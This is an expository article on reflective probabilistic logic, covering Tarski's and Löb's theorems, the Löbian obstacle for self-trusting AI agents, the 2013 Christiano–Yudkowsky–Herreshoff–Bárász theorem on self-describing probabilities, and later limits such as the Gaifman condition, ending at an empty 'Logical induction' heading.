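# Reflective probabilistic logic and the undefinability of truth

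## Tarski's theorem and the problem of a reasoner that trusts itself

Reflective probabilistic logic is the study of formal languages that contain a symbol for the probabilities of their own sentences. It starts from a theorem that the logician Alfred Tarski published in the 1930s, which shows that a consistent formal system with enough arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proved that such a system can contain a probability function over its own sentences, provided the function describes itself only to within an arbitrarily small margin. The work came out of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. The four had in mind a program that acts only on what it can prove and must decide whether to rely on a successor with the same proof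 system.

### Languages, theories and models

A formal language is a set of symbols with exact rules for combining them into sentences. The language of arithmetic has symbols for zero, addition, multiplication and equality, variables that range over numbers, and the logical words "not", "and", "or", "if … then", "for all" and "there exists". A formula with a free variable expresses a property. For instance, "there is a y such that x = y + y" expresses that x is even. Replacing x with a number turns the formula into a sentence.

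A theory consists of some axioms and everything that follows from them by the rules of logic. The usual theory of the natural numbers is Peano arithmetic, whose axioms state the basic properties of addition and multiplication, along with the principle of induction. A theory is consistent if it does not prove a contradiction, and complete if, for every sentence, it proves either the sentence or its negation.

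A model of a theory is a structure, consisting of a collection of objects and an interpretation of each symbol, in which all the axioms hold. Every sentence is either true or false in a given model. The standard model of arithmetic is the sequence 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, but Peano arithmetic has other models too. We can build one by adding a new name c to the language, along with the infinitely many axioms c > 0, c > 1, c > 2 and so on. A proof uses only finitely many axioms, and any finite set of the new ones holds in the standard model if c is a large enough number. The enlarged theory is therefore consistent, and Kurt Gödel proved that every consistent theory has a model. In this model, which logicians call nonstandard, all the axioms of Peano arithmetic still hold, but c is larger than every ordinary number. Its fractions include 1/c, which is an infinitesimal, meaning that it is greater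 than zero but smaller than 1/n for every ordinary positive n. The 2013 theorem relies on the leeway that such infinitesimals provide.

### How a sentence comes to be about itself

The liar paradox is about sentences, so expressing it in arithmetic requires a way to refer to sentences using numbers. Gödel provided one in 1931 by giving every sentence φ a code number, written ⌜φ⌝. One simple scheme numbers the symbols and encodes a string of them as a product of prime powers. With such a code, facts about grammar and proof can be stated as facts about numbers. For example, an arithmetic formula Prov(x) holds exactly when x is the code of a provable sentence.

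Self-reference then comes from the diagonal lemma. For every formula A(x) with one free variable there is a sentence D such that the theory proves

D ↔ A(⌜D⌝).

In other words, D is provably equivalent to the claim that D has property A. The philosopher W. V. Quine made an English version of this famous, along these lines: "has property A when placed after its own quotation" has property A when placed after its own quotation. Placing the quoted phrase after its own quotation produces that same sentence.

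*Supplement to Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* (Raatikainen, 2015) sets out the formal proof, which uses substitution where Quine used quotation. Let B(x) be the formula "substituting the number x into the formula with code x yields a sentence whose code has property A". Let k be the code of B(x), and let D be the sentence B(k). D then states that substituting k into the formula with code k yields a sentence whose code has property A. But the formula with code k is B(x), and substituting k into it yields D. The calculation can be carried out within the theory, which therefore proves that D is true if and only if D's code has property A. Strictly speaking, D is a statement about a large number and does not refer to itself, but this makes no difference to the proof.

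### Tarski's theorem

A truth predicate for a language is a formula True(x) that holds of the code of a sentence exactly when the sentence is true. Tarski's minimum condition on such a formula is the T-schema:

φ ↔ True(⌜φ⌝), for every sentence φ.

"Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white, and likewise for everything else one can write down. The condition looks too weak to cause trouble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) gives the refutation in a few lines. Apply the diagonal lemma to the formula "not True(x)". The result is a liar sentence λ, for which the theory proves

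λ ↔ not True(⌜λ⌝).

The T-schema, applied to λ, gives

λ ↔ True(⌜λ⌝).

The sentence λ is equivalent to ¬True(⌜λ⌝), and the T-schema makes it equivalent to True(⌜λ⌝), so True(⌜λ⌝) holds if and only if it does not. Any theory that extends arithmetic and contains the T-schema for all its own sentences is therefore inconsistent. The same argument, applied to the standard model, shows that no formula of arithmetic defines the set of codes of true arithmetical sentences. Gödel apparently had this result before Tarski did.

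Tarski's theorem still allows truth to be defined in some cases. Set theory can define truth for arithmetic, but not for itself.

### What it costs to avoid the liar

Tarski built on that last fact by proposing a hierarchy of languages L₀, L₁, L₂ and so on, in which each language has a truth predicate that applies only to sentences lower down. This rules out the liar sentence, but it also rules out much of ordinary speech. The philosopher Saul Kripke gave the standard example in 1975. Suppose Nixon asserts that everything Jones says about Watergate is true, while Jones asserts that most of what Nixon says about Watergate is false. Each sentence would have to be at a higher level than the other, so the hierarchy has no place for the pair. Yet the two remarks are usually harmless. They produce a paradox only if everything else Jones said is true and exactly half of Nixon's other remarks are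 false. Reasoning about one's own reasoning involves the same kind of loop, so a rule that forbids such loops also forbids that reasoning.

Kripke's alternative keeps a single language and leaves some sentences without a truth value. The truth predicate starts out undefined everywhere. At the next stage it becomes true of the sentences that already count as true, such as "2 + 2 = 4", and false of those that already count as false. The stage after that settles sentences about the truth of those sentences, and so on through infinitely many stages. Sentences keep the values they receive, so the process eventually stops adding anything. At that point φ and True(⌜φ⌝) have the same status for every φ, and the language contains its own truth predicate. The liar sentence never receives a value.

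The language cannot express that last fact. If it had a predicate for "undefined", one could form the sentence "This sentence is either false or undefined" and the paradox would return. Describing the liar's status requires a richer language, as Kripke conceded: "The ghost of the Tarski hierarchy is still with us." Christiano and his co-authors make a more practical complaint in MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper*. Nothing limits the number of undefined sentences, and many of the properties that would interest someone studying self-reference end up undefined along with the pathological cases.

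One can also keep the truth predicate and change the logic. In *Truth and meaningfulness*, Nik Weaver (2025) argues that the T-schema makes sense only for meaningful sentences, and that a grammatical sentence may be meaningless once the truth predicate can apply to sentences about truth. His T-schema is therefore conditional. If φ is meaningful, then the equivalence of φ and True(⌜φ⌝) is assertible, meaning that reason compels us to affirm it. Weaver also argues for intuitionistic logic, which does not assume "φ or not φ" and does not allow φ to be inferred from "not not φ".

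If the liar sentence is meaningful, the T-schema applies to it and 0 = 1 is assertible. If it is not meaningful, then it is not true, which is what the liar sentence amounts to, so it is assertible and therefore meaningful. Assuming that the liar is not meaningful thus leads to a contradiction, so it is not not meaningful. In classical logic, it follows that the liar is meaningful and that 0 = 1 is assertible. Intuitionistic logic does not allow the step from "not not meaningful" to "meaningful", so the liar's meaningfulness stays unsettled. In *A formal system for reasoning about assertibility, truth, and meaningfulness*, Weaver (2025) proves that a small system of this kind is consistent, though its language has no "for all" or "there exists".

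Weaver has to give up the release law, which says that if φ is assertible, then φ. Most people would take this principle for granted, but as a general implication it revives the paradox for the sentence "This sentence is not assertible". Weaver's system also refutes the claim that 0 = 1 is not assertible. Constructively, this means only that one cannot rule out that 0 = 1 is assertible, but a reasoner looking for grounds to trust its own conclusions would want to rule that out.

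### Löb's theorem

Perhaps such a reasoner can do without a truth predicate. Unlike True(x), the formula Prov(x) is definable in arithmetic, and trust in a theory seems to need only half of a T-schema:

Prov(⌜φ⌝) → φ, for every sentence φ.

This is the soundness schema for the theory, under which whatever the theory proves holds. Martin Löb showed in 1955 how little of this schema a theory can prove about itself. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) recounts that the logician Leon Henkin had asked about sentences that assert their own provability, in contrast to Gödel's sentence, which asserts its own unprovability. Löb answered with a general theorem that if a theory T proves Prov(⌜φ⌝) → φ, then T already proves φ.

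The proof runs as follows, with the corner quotes dropped for legibility. Suppose T proves Prov(φ) → φ.

1. By the diagonal lemma there is a sentence ψ such that T proves ψ ↔ (Prov(ψ) → φ). Informally, ψ is "If this sentence is provable, then φ."
2. If ψ is provable, then so is "Prov(ψ) → φ", and T can verify this. So T proves Prov(ψ) → (Prov(Prov(ψ)) → Prov(φ)).
3. T also proves Prov(ψ) → Prov(Prov(ψ)), because checking a proof is a finite computation that T can reproduce. Hence T proves Prov(ψ) → Prov(φ).
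4. Together with the initial supposition, this gives Prov(ψ) → φ.
5. By step 1, that is equivalent to ψ. So T has proved ψ, and therefore T also proves Prov(ψ).
6. Steps 4 and 5 yield φ.

Setting φ to 0 = 1 gives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem: a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

Replacing proof with belief leads to the same problem. The argument uses the self-referential sentence ψ and three rules for the operator Prov, and Ahrenbach points out that belief in KD45, the standard modal logic of belief, obeys the same three rules. If KD45's idealised agent can also consider self-referential sentences, Löb's theorem holds for its beliefs. KD45 has an axiom that the agent never believes a contradiction, but together with Löb's theorem this axiom implies that the agent does believe one. Richard Montague found a similar inconsistency for knowledge in 1963.

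### The Löbian obstacle

Mathematicians have long tolerated this limitation, and they prove theorems in Peano arithmetic without first proving that Peano arithmetic is sound. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff pointed out in 2013 that the limitation is harder to ignore for a machine that may act only on proof. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, retells their example. A machine M reasons in a system S and may take a certain action only once it has proved a sentence A₀. To save effort, M builds an assistant that also reasons in S, and the assistant reports a proof of A₀. Although M knows exactly how the assistant works, it can conclude only that A₀ is provable in S. To infer A₀ from this, M needs an instance of the soundness schema, which by Löb's theorem it can prove only if it can prove A₀ anyway. M therefore has to fetch the proof and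 check it line by line, even though it already knows that the check will succeed.

Even that remedy is unavailable for a successor, because M must approve the successor before it has proved anything. Suppose M is considering a faster replacement that will take any action S proves to be good. To approve it on these grounds, M must prove that for every action, if S proves the action good, then it is good. By Löb's theorem, S can prove this only if it already proves every action good, including disastrous ones. M can approve a successor that uses a weaker system whose soundness S does prove, but that successor can approve only a still weaker one, so each generation has less mathematics to reason with than the last. This problem is called the Löbian obstacle.

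An obvious fix is to let M act on a proof that A₀ is provable, as well as on a proof of A₀. This handles the assistant's case, but Weaver gives others that it misses. M might prove "either A₀, or A₀ is provable" without being able to prove either one. Or M might prove that every instance of a general claim is provable and still be unable to prove the general claim. No consistent system strong enough for arithmetic can always prove the general claim in such cases. Every such system can prove that, for each number n, "n is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1" is provable, but if it could also prove the general statement, it would prove its own consistency.

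A truth predicate would let M reason that A₀ is true in either case, but by Tarski's theorem a predicate that covers M's whole language is inconsistent. One that covers only the original language does not apply to proofs that use the predicate. Weaver instead lets M act on assertibility. The resulting system proves that all its own theorems are assertible, and it is consistent if S is sound, but it lacks the release law, so M still cannot infer a statement from its assertibility. Self-reference is also a problem for machines that do not act on proofs. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no program that always halts can approve exactly those changes to an agent that improve it.

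MIRI cared because it expected advanced AI systems to rewrite themselves, and it wanted a design whose good behaviour would survive the rewriting. Until early 2013 it was called the Singularity Institute and worked mostly on public outreach; it then turned to technical research. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, the core result about probability came from an experimental one-week workshop with only four researchers in November 2012, whose success prompted a series of workshops. The first of these, in April 2013, had 12 participants over three weeks, and Christiano's framework was among the three problems on which they made the most progress. The review describes probabilistic metamathematics, the project of assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences including those about the probabilities themselves, as an open problem in its own right. It was also one possible way to solve the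 problem of how an agent can approve a successor that reasons as powerfully as it does, which MIRI called the tiling agents problem.

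## The 2013 theorem: a probability function that describes itself to within any margin

Each possible truth value of the liar sentence implies the other. Christiano proposed letting such sentences have probabilities between 0 and 1. He brought the idea to the November 2012 workshop, where the four researchers spent most of the week proving that one version after another could not work. They did not find a working version until after the workshop was due to end. They released a draft, *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, in March 2013.

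### Coherent probabilities

Let T be a consistent theory, such as Peano arithmetic, in a language L, and let P assign a number to each sentence of L. Christiano and his co-authors call P coherent if there is a probability distribution over models such that P(φ) is the probability that φ holds in a model drawn from it. For example, if the distribution puts weight 0.7 on one model and 0.3 on another, and φ holds only in the second, then P(φ) = 0.3. Contradictions hold in no model, so they get probability 0, and tautologies get 1. If the distribution covers only models of T, every theorem of T also gets probability 1, however long its shortest proof. Unlike any real machine, a coherent reasoner therefore never has to work out what follows from its axioms.

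The authors also gave three axioms for coherence that do not mention models:

1. P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ), for all φ and ψ.
2. P(φ) = 1 if φ is a tautology.
3. P(φ) = 0 if φ is a contradiction.

One can recover a distribution from such a P by building a complete theory at random. The procedure goes through all the sentences in a fixed order, skipping any that earlier choices already settle. It adds each remaining sentence with its conditional probability given the choices so far, and otherwise adds the sentence's negation. The resulting theory is complete and consistent, so it has a model. The conditional probability of any given φ changes during the process, but its expected value stays the same, and it ends at 1 if the theory contains φ and at 0 if it does not. The theory therefore contains φ with probability P(φ).

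Readers of *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"*, an online guide to the paper, noticed that they could not derive P(p and q) = P(q and p) from the three axioms. It does not follow from them, because all three still hold if one distribution over models is used for sentences whose first conjunct is p and a different one for sentences whose first conjunct is q. Requiring that logically equivalent sentences have equal probabilities and that no probability is negative fixes the problem. The third axiom is then unnecessary, as the mathematician John Baez thought when he discussed the draft in 2013. If φ is a contradiction, "φ and φ" and "φ and not φ" are both equivalent to φ, so the first axiom gives P(φ) = 2P(φ), and therefore P(φ) = 0. The rest of the paper works equally well with the corrected list.

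### Why exact self-description fails

The language L′ extends L with a symbol Pr for the probabilities themselves. Pr applies to the code numbers of sentences, so Pr(φ) is short for Pr(⌜φ⌝), and φ may itself contain Pr. Philosophers call such a notion of probability typefree. *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability* (2022) points out that most work on rational belief applies probability only to propositions that do not mention probability.

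Ordinary situations can require more than that. In *Self-Referential Probability*, Campbell-Moore (2016) adapts an example from the philosopher Hilary Greaves. Alice is up for promotion, but her insecure boss will promote her only if she seems to lack confidence, and she is bad at pretending. So she will get the promotion if and only if her degree of belief that she will get it is below 1/2.

Coherence alone does not connect Pr to P. The axioms of T do not mention Pr, so a coherent P could assign 1 to φ and 0 to the sentence "Pr(φ) = 1". A natural requirement is that, for every sentence φ of L′ and all rational numbers a and b,

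a < P(φ) < b if and only if P(a < Pr(φ) < b) = 1.

No coherent P meets this requirement. The diagonal lemma provides a sentence G for which T proves

G ↔ Pr(G) < 1.

If P(G) is less than 1, the requirement gives probability 1 to "Pr(G) < 1". That sentence is equivalent to G, so P(G) = 1. But if P(G) = 1, then "Pr(G) < 1" has probability 1, and the requirement, read from right to left, implies that P(G) is less than 1.

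Campbell-Moore gives a related principle, that if P(φ) = x then P(Pr(φ) = x) = 1, which also conflicts with the probability axioms. In Alice's case, no level of confidence satisfies both. If she is 40% confident of promotion, and certain that she is 40% confident, she should be certain of getting it. If she is 50% confident or more, and certain of that, she should be certain of not getting it.

### A margin of error

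The argument about G needs both directions of the "if and only if". Christiano and his co-authors kept only the direction from left to right, which later writers call the outer reflection principle:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < Pr(φ) < b) = 1.

Suppose P(φ) = 0.7. Then P gives probability 1 to the sentence "Pr(φ) lies between 0.69999 and 0.70001", and to the same sentence with any narrower margin, but it need not give probability 1 to "Pr(φ) = 0.7".

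The principle has a useful contrapositive:

if P(a ≤ Pr(φ) ≤ b) > 0, then a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b.

If P(φ) is less than a, it lies strictly between −1 and a, so "Pr(φ) < a" has probability 1 and "a ≤ Pr(φ) ≤ b" has probability 0. The same reasoning applies if P(φ) is greater than b. So if "a ≤ Pr(φ) ≤ b" has positive probability, then a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b.

Consider the sentence "You assign this sentence a probability below 30%", or formally

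W ↔ Pr(W) < 0.3.

Suppose that P(W) = 0.2. This lies between 0.1 and 0.3, so by the outer reflection principle "Pr(W) < 0.3" has probability 1. But that sentence is equivalent to W, so P(W) would have to be 1. Suppose instead that P(W) = 0.4. This lies between 0.3 and 0.5, so "Pr(W) > 0.3" has probability 1, and P(W) would have to be 0. Every other value except 0.3 fails in the same way.

That leaves P(W) = 0.3. The principle now applies only to intervals that have 0.3 strictly inside them, such as 0.299 to 0.301. Knowing that Pr(W) lies in such an interval doesn't determine whether it is below 0.3, so no contradiction follows. Since W is equivalent to "Pr(W) < 0.3", that sentence has probability 0.3, and "Pr(W) ≥ 0.3" has probability 0.7. A reasoner with these beliefs is certain that its probability for W is within a billionth of 0.3, but only 30% confident that this probability is below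 0.3.

Nonstandard models of arithmetic make this possible. In models with a total weight of 0.3, Pr(W) is infinitesimally less than 0.3. In the others, it is equal to 0.3 or infinitesimally greater.

The sentence G is a more uncomfortable case, because the reasoner is certain of something false. The outer reflection principle still rules out any P(G) below 1, so P(G) = 1, and the equivalent sentence "Pr(G) < 1" also has probability 1. Yet "Pr(G) < 1" is false of P. The error is smaller than any ordinary fraction, because in the models Pr(G) falls short of 1 by an infinitesimal.

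### The existence proof

It remains to show that some P satisfies the principle for all sentences at once. The proof uses a fixed-point theorem, and the sentence W illustrates the idea. Each candidate value x for P(W) determines which probabilities for W are compatible with knowing x to within any margin. If x is below 0.3, the only compatible probability is 1, and if x is above 0.3, it is 0. If x is exactly 0.3, any probability from 0 to 1 is compatible. On a graph, the compatible probabilities form a horizontal line at height 1, a vertical drop at 0.3, and a horizontal line at height 0. The diagonal, where the probability equals x, crosses the vertical part at 0.3. With exact knowledge of x, the vertical part would be missing and the diagonal would pass through the gap.

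The full proof does the same for every sentence of L′ together.

1. Let A be the set of coherent functions on L′ that give every axiom of T probability 1. It is nonempty because T has a model. It is convex, meaning that a weighted average of two members is also a member, because a mixture of two distributions over models is another such distribution. It is also compact: every sequence of members has a subsequence whose values converge on every sentence, and the limit is again a member.
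2. For each P in A, let f(P) be the set of functions in A that describe P correctly. A function Q belongs to f(P) if Q(a < Pr(φ) < b) = 1 whenever a < P(φ) < b.
3. Each f(P) is nonempty. The axioms of T do not mention Pr, so we can choose its values freely, and any finite number of correct statements about P hold together in some model of T. By the same argument that produced a nonstandard model of arithmetic, some model satisfies all of them at once. Let Q put all its weight on that model. Each f(P) is also convex, because if two functions give a sentence probability 1, so does their average.
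4. The graph of f is closed. Suppose that the functions Pₙ converge to P, that the functions Qₙ converge to Q, and that each Qₙ describes Pₙ correctly. If P(φ) lies strictly between a and b, then so does Pₙ(φ) from some n onwards. From there on Qₙ gives "a < Pr(φ) < b" probability 1, and so does the limit Q. Hence Q describes P correctly.
5. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, in its version for infinite-dimensional spaces, states that under these conditions some P belongs to f(P). This P describes itself correctly.

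Step 4 relies on the strict inequalities, and the authors tried and failed to do without them. The sentence W shows that the version with ≤ is impossible. That version would still force P(W) to be 0.3, which lies between 0.3 and 0.4 if the endpoints count. "Pr(W) ≥ 0.3" would then have probability 1, so W would have probability 0, which contradicts P(W) = 0.3.

There may be many such functions P. For example, if S is a sentence equivalent to "Pr(S) > 0.5", one such function gives S probability 1 and another gives it 0. The theorem gives no reason to prefer either.

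The proof also gives no way to compute P, because Kakutani's theorem guarantees a fixed point without locating it. No other proof could give one either, since no program can compute a coherent P for a theory like Peano arithmetic. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* includes a short argument for this. Such a program could approximate P(φ) until it had ruled out either 0 or 1, and so sort all sentences into two groups, with the provable ones in one group and the refutable ones in the other, which no program can do. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives a computable algorithm that assigns probabilities to claims about its own probabilities, but it keeps refining those values as it runs.

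### Early objections

In the first draft, the theorem required the outer reflection principle only for sentences of L, which do not contain Pr. A reader pointed out that this made the theorem trivial. One could take a single model of T, let P be 1 for the sentences true in it and 0 for the rest, and let Pr copy those values. The principle would never apply to a sentence about its own probability. Christiano agreed and corrected the statement to cover L′, which the proof already covered. A function that takes only the values 0 and 1 cannot satisfy the corrected requirement, since P(W) must be 0.3.

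Benja Fallenstein, who later worked at MIRI, noticed a further restriction. The theorem starts with a theory in L and adds Pr afterwards, so Pr cannot appear in the axioms. Peano arithmetic has an induction axiom for each formula of its language. Without such axioms for formulas containing Pr, a reasoner could not use induction on its own probabilities. Fallenstein proposed allowing any axioms that are consistent with every coherent way for Pr to behave, which is the condition step 3 needs. Christiano accepted the proposal.

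The wider condition still excludes some axioms the authors wanted. MIRI (2013) announced that the same framework yields a set theory in which every property determines a set, an assumption that leads to Russell's paradox in ordinary logic. Let R be the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. In the probabilistic version, "x is in R" has the same probability as "x is not in x". Substituting R for x gives "R is in R" the same probability as its negation, so that probability must be 1/2. Most coherent functions violate this requirement, so such a theory needs a separate proof.

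The reader who found the error in the draft also made a deeper objection: the authors describe P from outside, using ordinary mathematics, and do not give a formula of L that defines it, so they may have brought back the metalanguage of Tarski's hierarchy without admitting it. That is a fair description of the 2013 theorem, but Sam Eisenstat and a co-author later showed in *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* that the outside description is avoidable. They wrote a formula that defines a coherent distribution satisfying the outer reflection principle for that same formula.

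The difficulty is in step 3. Once a formula fixes the values of Pr, T might prove something about them that conflicts with a candidate P. Eisenstat and his co-author get around this by making the distribution unpredictable from T. Their procedure first searches for a proof in T that the distribution does not have some particular finite pattern of values. If it finds one, it outputs that pattern, making the proved statement false. A consistent T therefore contains no such proof, and the procedure goes on to output a self-describing distribution. A program could carry this out with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program ever stops. The drawback is that T can prove very little about the distribution's particular values, so an agent reasoning in T would learn little about its own beliefs by proof.

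Abram Demski, who was also working on probabilities for logical sentences, worried that a one-way principle is too weak. Some existing theories of truth kept only the half of the T-schema that says "if φ, then φ is true" and gave up "if φ is true, then φ", so they counted too many sentences as true. The outer reflection principle looked to him like a probabilistic version of the half they kept. Christiano replied that the contrapositive gives the other half, with ≤ in place of <. Demski then suggested that the strict version might follow too, so that if "a < Pr(φ) < b" has probability 1, P(φ) lies strictly between a and b. Christiano pointed out that P(φ) could equal a or b. For example, "Pr(G) < 1" has probability 1, but P(G) = 1.

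Christiano would have preferred exact statements, but he thought the limitation was modest. He compared it to programming, where he never relied on two floating-point numbers being exactly equal. Demski found this sufficient. Christiano's answer is a good one for any single sentence, but it does not help with the general claim that the outer reflection principle holds for all sentences. P cannot give that claim probability 1.

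### Is it a definition of truth?

MIRI called the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem and said it seemed to be the first definition of truth expressive enough for reflective reasoning. Christiano presented it at Harvard in October 2013 in a talk titled *Probabilistic Metamathematics and the Definability of Truth*.

Taken literally, the paper's title claims too much. Tarski's theorem is about what a formula can define, whereas Pr is a new symbol, and the 2013 theorem shows only that it has a suitable interpretation. A sentence with probability 1 can also be false. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, T stays consistent if we add the false axiom "T is inconsistent". The 2013 theorem, applied to the enlarged theory, gives a self-describing P that assigns this axiom probability 1. The outer reflection principle guarantees only that P is accurate about its own values, to within any margin.

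The title is more reasonable if one thinks of probabilities as replacing truth values. Kripke's language cannot express that its liar sentence has no truth value. In L′ every sentence has a probability, and the language can express that probability to within any margin, even for a sentence like W. Classical logic also still holds, so "W or not W" has probability 1 although neither W nor its negation does.

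"Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic" concludes that Tarski's result stems, in a sense, from the "infinite precision" that complete certainty requires. This correctly explains why the proof works, since any margin of error, however small, keeps the diagonal sentence from producing a contradiction. But L′ still has no truth predicate, and the paradox returns if the self-description is exact. The paper proves that a language can express its own probabilities approximately, which nobody had shown before but is a weaker claim than the one in the title.

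## What the reasoner cannot believe about itself, and what rival accounts give up

The outer reflection principle is a fact about P, stated from outside the language. An agent deciding whether to rely on its own reasoning, or on a successor's, would want to believe that fact in general. Inside L′ the general claim is a single sentence, the inner reflection principle:

for all φ, a and b, if a < Pr(φ) < b, then Pr(a < Pr(φ) < b) = 1.

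A coherent P that satisfies the outer principle must assign probability 0 to the conjunction of the inner principle and the claim that Pr is coherent.

### A principle with probability zero

The proof needs only the sentence G from the previous section, which is equivalent to "Pr(G) < 1" and has probability 1 by the outer principle. Consider a model in which G is true, the inner principle holds, and Pr is coherent and gives every theorem of T probability 1.

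1. G is true, so Pr(G) < 1.
2. By the inner principle, with a = −1 and b = 1, Pr gives probability 1 to "−1 < Pr(G) < 1".
3. T proves that this statement implies G. Since Pr is coherent, Pr(G) = 1, which contradicts step 1.

So no such model exists, which means the inner principle and the coherence of Pr can both hold only in models where G is false. Those models have a total probability of 0.

Researchers at MIRI published the same result after looking for a logic that would assign its own reflection principle a positive probability. They had hoped to gain reflective power by conditioning on the principle repeatedly, but one cannot condition on a statement with probability 0.

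P can still assign probability 1 to the claim that Pr is coherent. If T is Peano arithmetic, we can add this claim to the axioms and the fixed-point proof still works, because the claim is true in the standard natural numbers when we interpret Pr as a candidate P. The resulting P satisfies the outer principle and assigns probability 0 to the inner one.

P can also assign probability 1 to the inner principle if we give up the outer one. To construct such a P, we start with a self-describing function from the 2013 theorem, interpret Pr as that function in the standard numbers, and let P be truth in the resulting model. The inner principle is true in that model, but it describes the original function rather than P. The two functions differ on G, since Pr(G) = 1 while P(G) = 0.

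When the outer principle holds and Pr is coherent, the inner principle fails only narrowly. In the models, Pr(G) = 1 − δ for some infinitesimal δ. By coherence, "Pr(G) < 1" also gets 1 − δ from Pr, where the inner principle requires exactly 1. A natural repair is to allow a margin of error ε:

if a < Pr(φ) < b, then Pr(a − ε < Pr(φ) < b + ε) > 1 − ε.

For any particular φ, a, b and ordinary positive ε, this follows from the outer principle. Suppose its probability were below 1. Then P would assign positive probability to the case where a < Pr(φ) < b but Pr assigns "a − ε < Pr(φ) < b + ε" at most 1 − ε. By the contrapositive of the outer principle, a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b, so P(φ) lies strictly between a − ε and b + ε. By the outer principle, P then assigns probability 1 to "a − ε < Pr(φ) < b + ε". Applying the principle again, P assigns probability 1 to the claim that Pr assigns this statement more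 than 1 − ε, which contradicts the supposition.

An agent would want the version that covers all φ in one sentence, but this does not follow from the separate cases, because in a nonstandard model "all φ" includes infinitely large code numbers that belong to no actual sentence. Christiano thought he could show that the general version is impossible for small ε, using a liar sentence built from a function on infinitely many probabilities. A continuous function on finitely many probabilities always has a fixed point, but with infinitely many, even a well-behaved function may move every point by at least some fixed distance. He asked others to check the argument, and suspected that it ruled out only a slightly stronger principle. Another suggestion was to let ε depend on φ, but nobody in the discussion had a good rule for choosing it. The question had come up in work on the procrastination paradox,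 in which an agent keeps putting off a task because it trusts itself to do it later.

### Certainty without an example

Fallenstein used G to prove that if T includes Peano arithmetic, P gives the standard models probability 0. P gives probability 1 to "Pr(G) < 1" and, by the outer principle, to "Pr(G) > 1 − 1/n" for every ordinary n. Probability distributions are normally countably additive, so if each statement in a countable list has probability 1, then with probability 1 they are all true together. So in almost every model, 1 − Pr(G) is positive but smaller than every ordinary fraction, and its reciprocal is larger than every ordinary number, which is impossible in a standard model.

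The reasoner need not be wrong about ordinary arithmetic. The 2013 theorem applies to any consistent T, and if T is the set of all true sentences of arithmetic, P gives each of them probability 1. The problem arises in sentences that contain Pr. For example, "for some n, Pr(G) ≤ 1 − 1/n" follows from "Pr(G) < 1" and has probability 1, but the reasoner gives "Pr(G) ≤ 1 − 1/n" probability 0 for every specific number n.

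This violates a requirement that the logician Haim Gaifman introduced in 1964, now called the Gaifman condition:

P(there is an x such that ψ(x)) = the limit, as n grows, of P(ψ(0) or ψ(1) or … or ψ(n)).

Campbell-Moore (2015) points out in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* that the construction by Christiano and his co-authors fails the condition as badly as possible, since the left side equals 1 and the right side equals 0.

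One reply is to give up countable additivity. In a lottery over the natural numbers where each number has probability 0, the winning number is almost surely greater than 10, greater than 1,000 and so on, although no number is greater than all the others. Such a distribution is finitely but not countably additive. Similarly, one can spread P over standard theories, which are complete theories that contain all the truths of arithmetic and in which Pr approximates an actual function. In each of these theories, Pr(G) is below 1 by some positive real amount or G is false, but for any given positive amount, the theories in which Pr(G) falls short of 1 by more than that have measure 0.

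This shows that the infinitesimals come from countable additivity, but it doesn't help the reasoner, whose probabilities for sentences have the same form as before. The reasoner is still certain that some n exists while rejecting each particular n.

The infinitesimals can also affect decisions. In the comments on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Yudkowsky's 2013 announcement of the theorem, a reader described an agent that can take a sure payoff of 5 or gamble. The gamble pays 10 if a sentence H is false and nothing if it is true, where H is equivalent to "Pr(H) < 0.1". The outer principle forces P(H) to be 0.1, so the gamble should be worth 9. But the agent may reach a different value if it is certain that it will take the 5 and compares its options by their expected payoff conditional on choosing them. In the models, the probability of gambling may then be a positive infinitesimal,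 and the outer principle does not constrain probabilities conditional on such an unlikely event. The agent can therefore be certain that H is more than 50% likely if it gambles. It then values the gamble at less than 5 and takes the sure payoff, as it was certain it would.

### The price of the Gaifman condition

No probability function that arithmetic can define meets this condition, though the condition sounds reasonable for anyone reasoning about numbers. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) prove this in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* using Tarski's theorem. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had wanted a system that could express scientific hypotheses in a rich enough language and assign them probabilities that a machine could compute.

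Suppose that P is coherent, gives the theorems of Peano arithmetic probability 1 and satisfies the Gaifman condition. Peano arithmetic proves or refutes every sentence that a finite calculation can check, so P gives the true ones probability 1 and the false ones 0. P is also right about "there is an x such that ψ(x)" if it is right about every instance of ψ(x). If the sentence is true, some instance has probability 1, so the sentence does too. If it is false, every finite disjunction of instances has probability 0, and by the Gaifman condition the sentence's probability is the limit of these, which is also 0. A "for all" sentence is equivalent to the negation of a "there is" sentence, so P is right about those as well. By induction on the number of quantifiers, P gives probability 1 to exactly the truths of arithmetic. A formula that defined P, even through closer and closer approximations,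 would therefore define arithmetical truth.

Anyone who insists on the standard numbers faces the same problem, because a countably additive distribution over models that contain only those numbers automatically satisfies the Gaifman condition, as Mercier and colleagues show.

A self-describing P can be definable in arithmetic or give every truth of arithmetic probability 1, but not both. The self-describing distribution that Eisenstat and his co-author constructed is definable in arithmetic, so it must give some truth of arithmetic a probability below 1.

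Without the Gaifman condition, some coherent functions are limit-computable. A program can produce guesses that converge to P(φ), but it cannot compute how close each guess is. Mercier and colleagues consider this useless for finite reasoners, but they prove that no coherent function is computable. Nor can a program produce lower bounds that rise towards P(φ) for every φ, because its lower bounds for "not φ" would give upper bounds for φ, and P would then be computable.

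### Logical induction

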